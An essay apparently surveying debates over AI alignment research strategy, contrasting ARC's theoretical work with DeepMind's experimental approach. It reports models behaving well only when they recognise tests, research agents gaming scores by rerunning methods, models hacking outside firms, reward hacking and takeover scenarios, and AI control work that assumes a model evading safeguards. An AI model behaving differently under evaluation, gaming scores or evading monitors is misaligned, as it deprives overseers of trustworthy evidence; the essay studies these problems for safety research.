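It is harder to say how long a result about what models choose to do will last. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a case. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey then computed a steering vector, which is roughly the difference between a network's internal activity on two contrasting prompts. Subtracting the vector made the model less inclined to treat a situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

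Worst-case theorists can point out that the tests had stopped measuring alignment, just as people had feared for years. Experimenters can reply that an experiment exposed the problem before Anthropic released the model. They could not have practised on it much earlier, because hardly any model showed this behaviour before 2025.

### Google DeepMind's reliance on gradual progress

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's safety plan and the assumptions behind it. They accept that other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether those would be ready in time. They find it plausible that very capable AI will arrive by 2030, so they focus on measures that developers can quickly add to present training methods. Under the plan, developers try to train an aligned model and, as a second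 line of defence, monitor it and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted employee.

The most important assumption here is approximate continuity, meaning that general abilities won't make large jumps relative to the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI systems did much of the research. If the assumption holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. Their methods then need to work only for the next few generations, not for arbitrarily capable AI.

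Shah and colleagues' approach can tolerate some sudden jumps in a model's abilities, as long as the jumps are rare, affect a narrow ability instead of everything at once, and don't take the model from hopeless to reliable in one step.

There is fairly good evidence that AI models' performance improves gradually with more training. One study predicted scores on broad collections of tests, with errors of up to 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times as much computing power. Another predicted a model's score to within 1 point using a twentieth of that model's computing power. A literature search found only a few tasks on which models had jumped from guessing to more than 90% accuracy. GPT-3 did so on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 on a task designed to trip up language models, each after roughly a tenfold or larger increase in training.

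Smooth improvement can still produce an abrupt change in what a model gets done. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The same progress would look steady if measured by single steps and sudden if measured by finished plans. Shah and colleagues concede that people usually care about the finished task, and that researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them. Even when abilities improve gradually, safety methods can still fail suddenly. The ability to spot tests may have improved gradually up to Sonnet 4.5, but scores on those tests went from informative to misleading between one model and the next.

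Shah and colleagues say that much of their research would lose its relevance if AI progress stalled, but most of the danger would disappear too. They also say that if a new kind of AI displaced the present one, many of their measures would no longer be appropriate and they would have to reconsider the whole approach. They argue that this is unlikely in the near future, because companies have invested so much in the present kind and it keeps improving. If a new kind did take over, a worst-case method would be valuable, provided its assumptions about AI were broad enough to cover the new kind.

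### Measuring progress on today's problems

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for a complete account of how a network works, which is closer to ARC's goal. It gave up that aim after it and others made disappointing progress. The team now picks a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and a proxy task on which it can measure progress with present models. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them, a suitable proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it.

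They adopted proxy tasks because they had found it easy to fool themselves. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They measured success by how accurately the parts added up to the original activity. The error shrank, but they didn't know what a smaller error was good for. They learned more from trying practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that detectors built from these parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

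In exploratory work, they try to get a good signal within two weeks on whether an idea is working, and recommend extending the deadline no more than once unless the project has produced something testable. They allow more time in fields where results come slowly. Christiano, by contrast, took more than a year to lose faith in iterated amplification, and ARC has spent several years on explanations without yet explaining a network of 432 parameters. ARC can fairly answer that fundamental theory is one of the slow fields. But the work on autoencoders shows the risk of using a measure of progress that has no agreed connection to safety.

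Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception altogether. The team accepts that its work would be less valuable if AGI turned out to be very different from today's language models, though it thinks the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar if they come soon. Where the available proxies are very poor, it usually prefers to wait for more capable models. That is reasonable if there will be time afterwards, but Christiano and his co-authors doubted this in the ELK report.

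A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer aim to solve misalignment, and that researchers instead look for easy ways to reduce the risk a little. It seemed to the commenter that everyone had given up. The commenter considered Nanda's programme more principled than most, but a step in the same direction. Someone replied that the great majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements. Another person agreed and didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought that small improvements could add up to a major reduction in risk.

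Fixes found through experiments on present AI systems can add up only if each one still works when the next arrives. If they all depend on people being able to recognise bad behaviour, they may all fail at the same time.

### Ten failures that AI agents could reduce

Automated research strengthens the case for experiments, because AI agents can try far more ideas than people can. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. The behaviours included deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

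For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could see one another's results. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data.

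Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If a model scored b before training and s afterwards, where 1 is perfect, the method had closed a fraction

(s − b)/(1 − b)

of the gap. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of it. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore couldn't win by fixing one narrow test and ignoring the others.

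For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas. On all seven failures that the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the results, while the researchers couldn't revise their proposals.

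In a smaller test closer to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These are impressive results for measurable failures. Chen and colleagues picked the failures because they can be measured, and name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a hard-to-supervise task. A benchmark can score a small model that states something it knows to be false, but nobody has a benchmark for tampering that no human would notice. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, agents have no score to improve, and when they trained against a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

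The study also has some ordinary limitations. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. The models became somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and the test for lost ability could miss drops of around 11 points. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but an agent that pursued high scores more strongly might hide its cheating better.

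### Why today's models seem low-risk

Whether experimental methods are keeping the strongest models safe is a separate question. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

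METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different danger and an earlier Anthropic report, had already found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk.

A model's limited ability is a good reason to believe it is safe today, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. If alignment training had been the main reason for METR's agreement, Steinhardt's optimism would have much stronger support. The review is consistent both with his view and with the fear that present methods have not yet been seriously tested.

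### When several methods fail for the same reason

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He means that people could no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He reached this estimate by looking at how the methods might fail together.

He divides most current research into three kinds. Some researchers adjust training in the hope that models will generalise well, which won't help if capable models learn to game any training. Others build monitoring and controls, which most people expect to fail once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment, which can show that there is a problem. The available responses are then more work of the first two kinds or a slowdown, and these may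 not be enough.

Multiple safeguards add less protection when they tend to fail together. Suppose three safeguards each have a 25% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, all three will fail about 1.6% of the time. If one underlying fact about AI determines whether they all work, all three will fail 25% of the time, and the second and third will add nothing.

Christiano doubts that people could rely on inventing a replacement after a breakdown. He thinks they could probably delay dangerous AI by months or years, though a four-year delay is less likely than not. Immediate threats would take up much of their attention. He also wouldn't count on them learning anything new from the breakdown. He thinks a model that tries to hack the AI company Hugging Face to earn reward would need only more intelligence, and no conceptual change, to become one that would try to take over the US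 government.

Christiano believes researchers can do much of the thinking in advance, partly because his 2016 description of advanced AI still fits the systems of 2026. He uses this continuity to justify working on future problems now. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar argument from continuity, but conclude that the more distant problems can be left until later.

His estimate implies a 70 to 80% chance that existing methods could work in principle. He concedes that an AI takeover would still be quite possible in that case because developers might apply the methods badly, and he calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. Suppose, for illustration, that existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down and that half of all breakdowns lead to a takeover. Breakdowns then contribute 12.5 percentage points of risk. If bad implementation leads to a takeover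 in one in six of the remaining cases, it contributes another 12.5 points. Careful applied work could then prevent as much harm as an entirely new method, and it would probably be easier.

There is evidence that implementation is poor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists several lapses, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Companies could avoid mistakes like this without theoretical advances.

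One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that any "existing techniques" deserved to be called that. The commenter thought most of what companies call alignment is more reinforcement learning, in settings only vaguely associated with good behaviour. As far as the commenter could tell, recent security incidents had occurred at similar rates in every company's models, even though the companies' alignment efforts differed a lot. The commenter added that developers had supervised their models so badly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking outside firms.

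Christiano replied that he does count such crude measures, including changes to training environments and a second model that monitors the first. He expects more benefit from them than the commenter does, and thinks developers are far from reaching the methods' limits. If the commenter is right about how crude the methods are, 20 to 30% may be too low, which strengthens the case for a backup. It would also mean that applied researchers have a lot of easy work left.

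### Does AI make theory more practical?

The objection that theoretical work is too slow has weakened now that AI proves major theorems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, in a form that lets a computer check every step. The proof establishes the part of ARC's assumption about prime factors that had depended on the hypothesis. ARC hopes to benefit from this kind of progress. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and it is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

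A proof helps only after somebody has stated the right problem. A computer that checked every line of the proofs about SSH would still have accepted the false assumption that the Terrapin attack exposed. Likewise, an AI might prove that a training method prevents deception under every condition in T without noticing that T omits an important condition.

AI systems are not yet good at judging safety research. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so the exact ranking means little. But if skill in mathematics brought good judgement about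 safety research, models that could prove famous theorems should have done much better.

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can automate a task more easily if they can tell when the AI has done it well. He therefore expects the quickest progress on research that experiments or formal methods can check. Conceptual research is harder, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and they disagree even about which existing alignment research is good.

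By this standard, AI should help ARC more with its present work than it would have with the builder-breaker game of 2021. ARC can compare a mechanistic estimate with a measured average, and a computer can check a proof about an estimator, but neither method can settle whether a failure story is plausible. Experiments on measurable failures are also easy to check, so AI speeds up both theory and experiments, and it is not obvious that theory gains more.

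Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will eventually help with conceptual research too, for instance by testing ways to supervise AIs that do such research. Christiano is more cautious about how soon this will happen. He thinks AI systems may keep producing conceptual "slop" that looks good in the short term, even when people most need new ideas. If so, people should work out in advance which problems AI systems should solve.

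### How the two sides would divide the work

In *My research methodology*, Christiano wanted theory and applied work to proceed in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so the field should not wait for theory. Developers would also need practice at making alignment techniques work in real systems. Experiments might also reveal an unexpected danger, or a fact that makes alignment easier, and people would want to know about either as early as possible.

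By 2026 he had come to think that the large majority of alignment research effort should go into scientific understanding, and a little into the most promising fundamentally new methods. He says he underrated such understanding in 2016. He is therefore arguing for ARC's work to receive a small share of the field's effort.

Researchers who favor experiments on present systems also see potential value in more ambitious or foundational work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it should continue, but wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. Shah and colleagues exclude slow, foundational research from their plan but acknowledge that it could bring greater safety benefits. One of their contributors, Jonah Brown-Cohen, is also the first author of the work on prover-estimator debate.

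AI control, for example, combines both approaches. Researchers assume that a model is misaligned and actively trying to get around their safeguards, then look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. Arb Research labels the target case of this research "worst-case", although researchers can experiment on present models. They are pessimistic about the AI's intentions but use evidence about what it can do.

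The remaining dispute is about what the next researcher should work on. Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues work like ARC's. Nanda's team would send most newcomers to practical problems because it believes researchers' tastes already draw them to open-ended science, but it says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.
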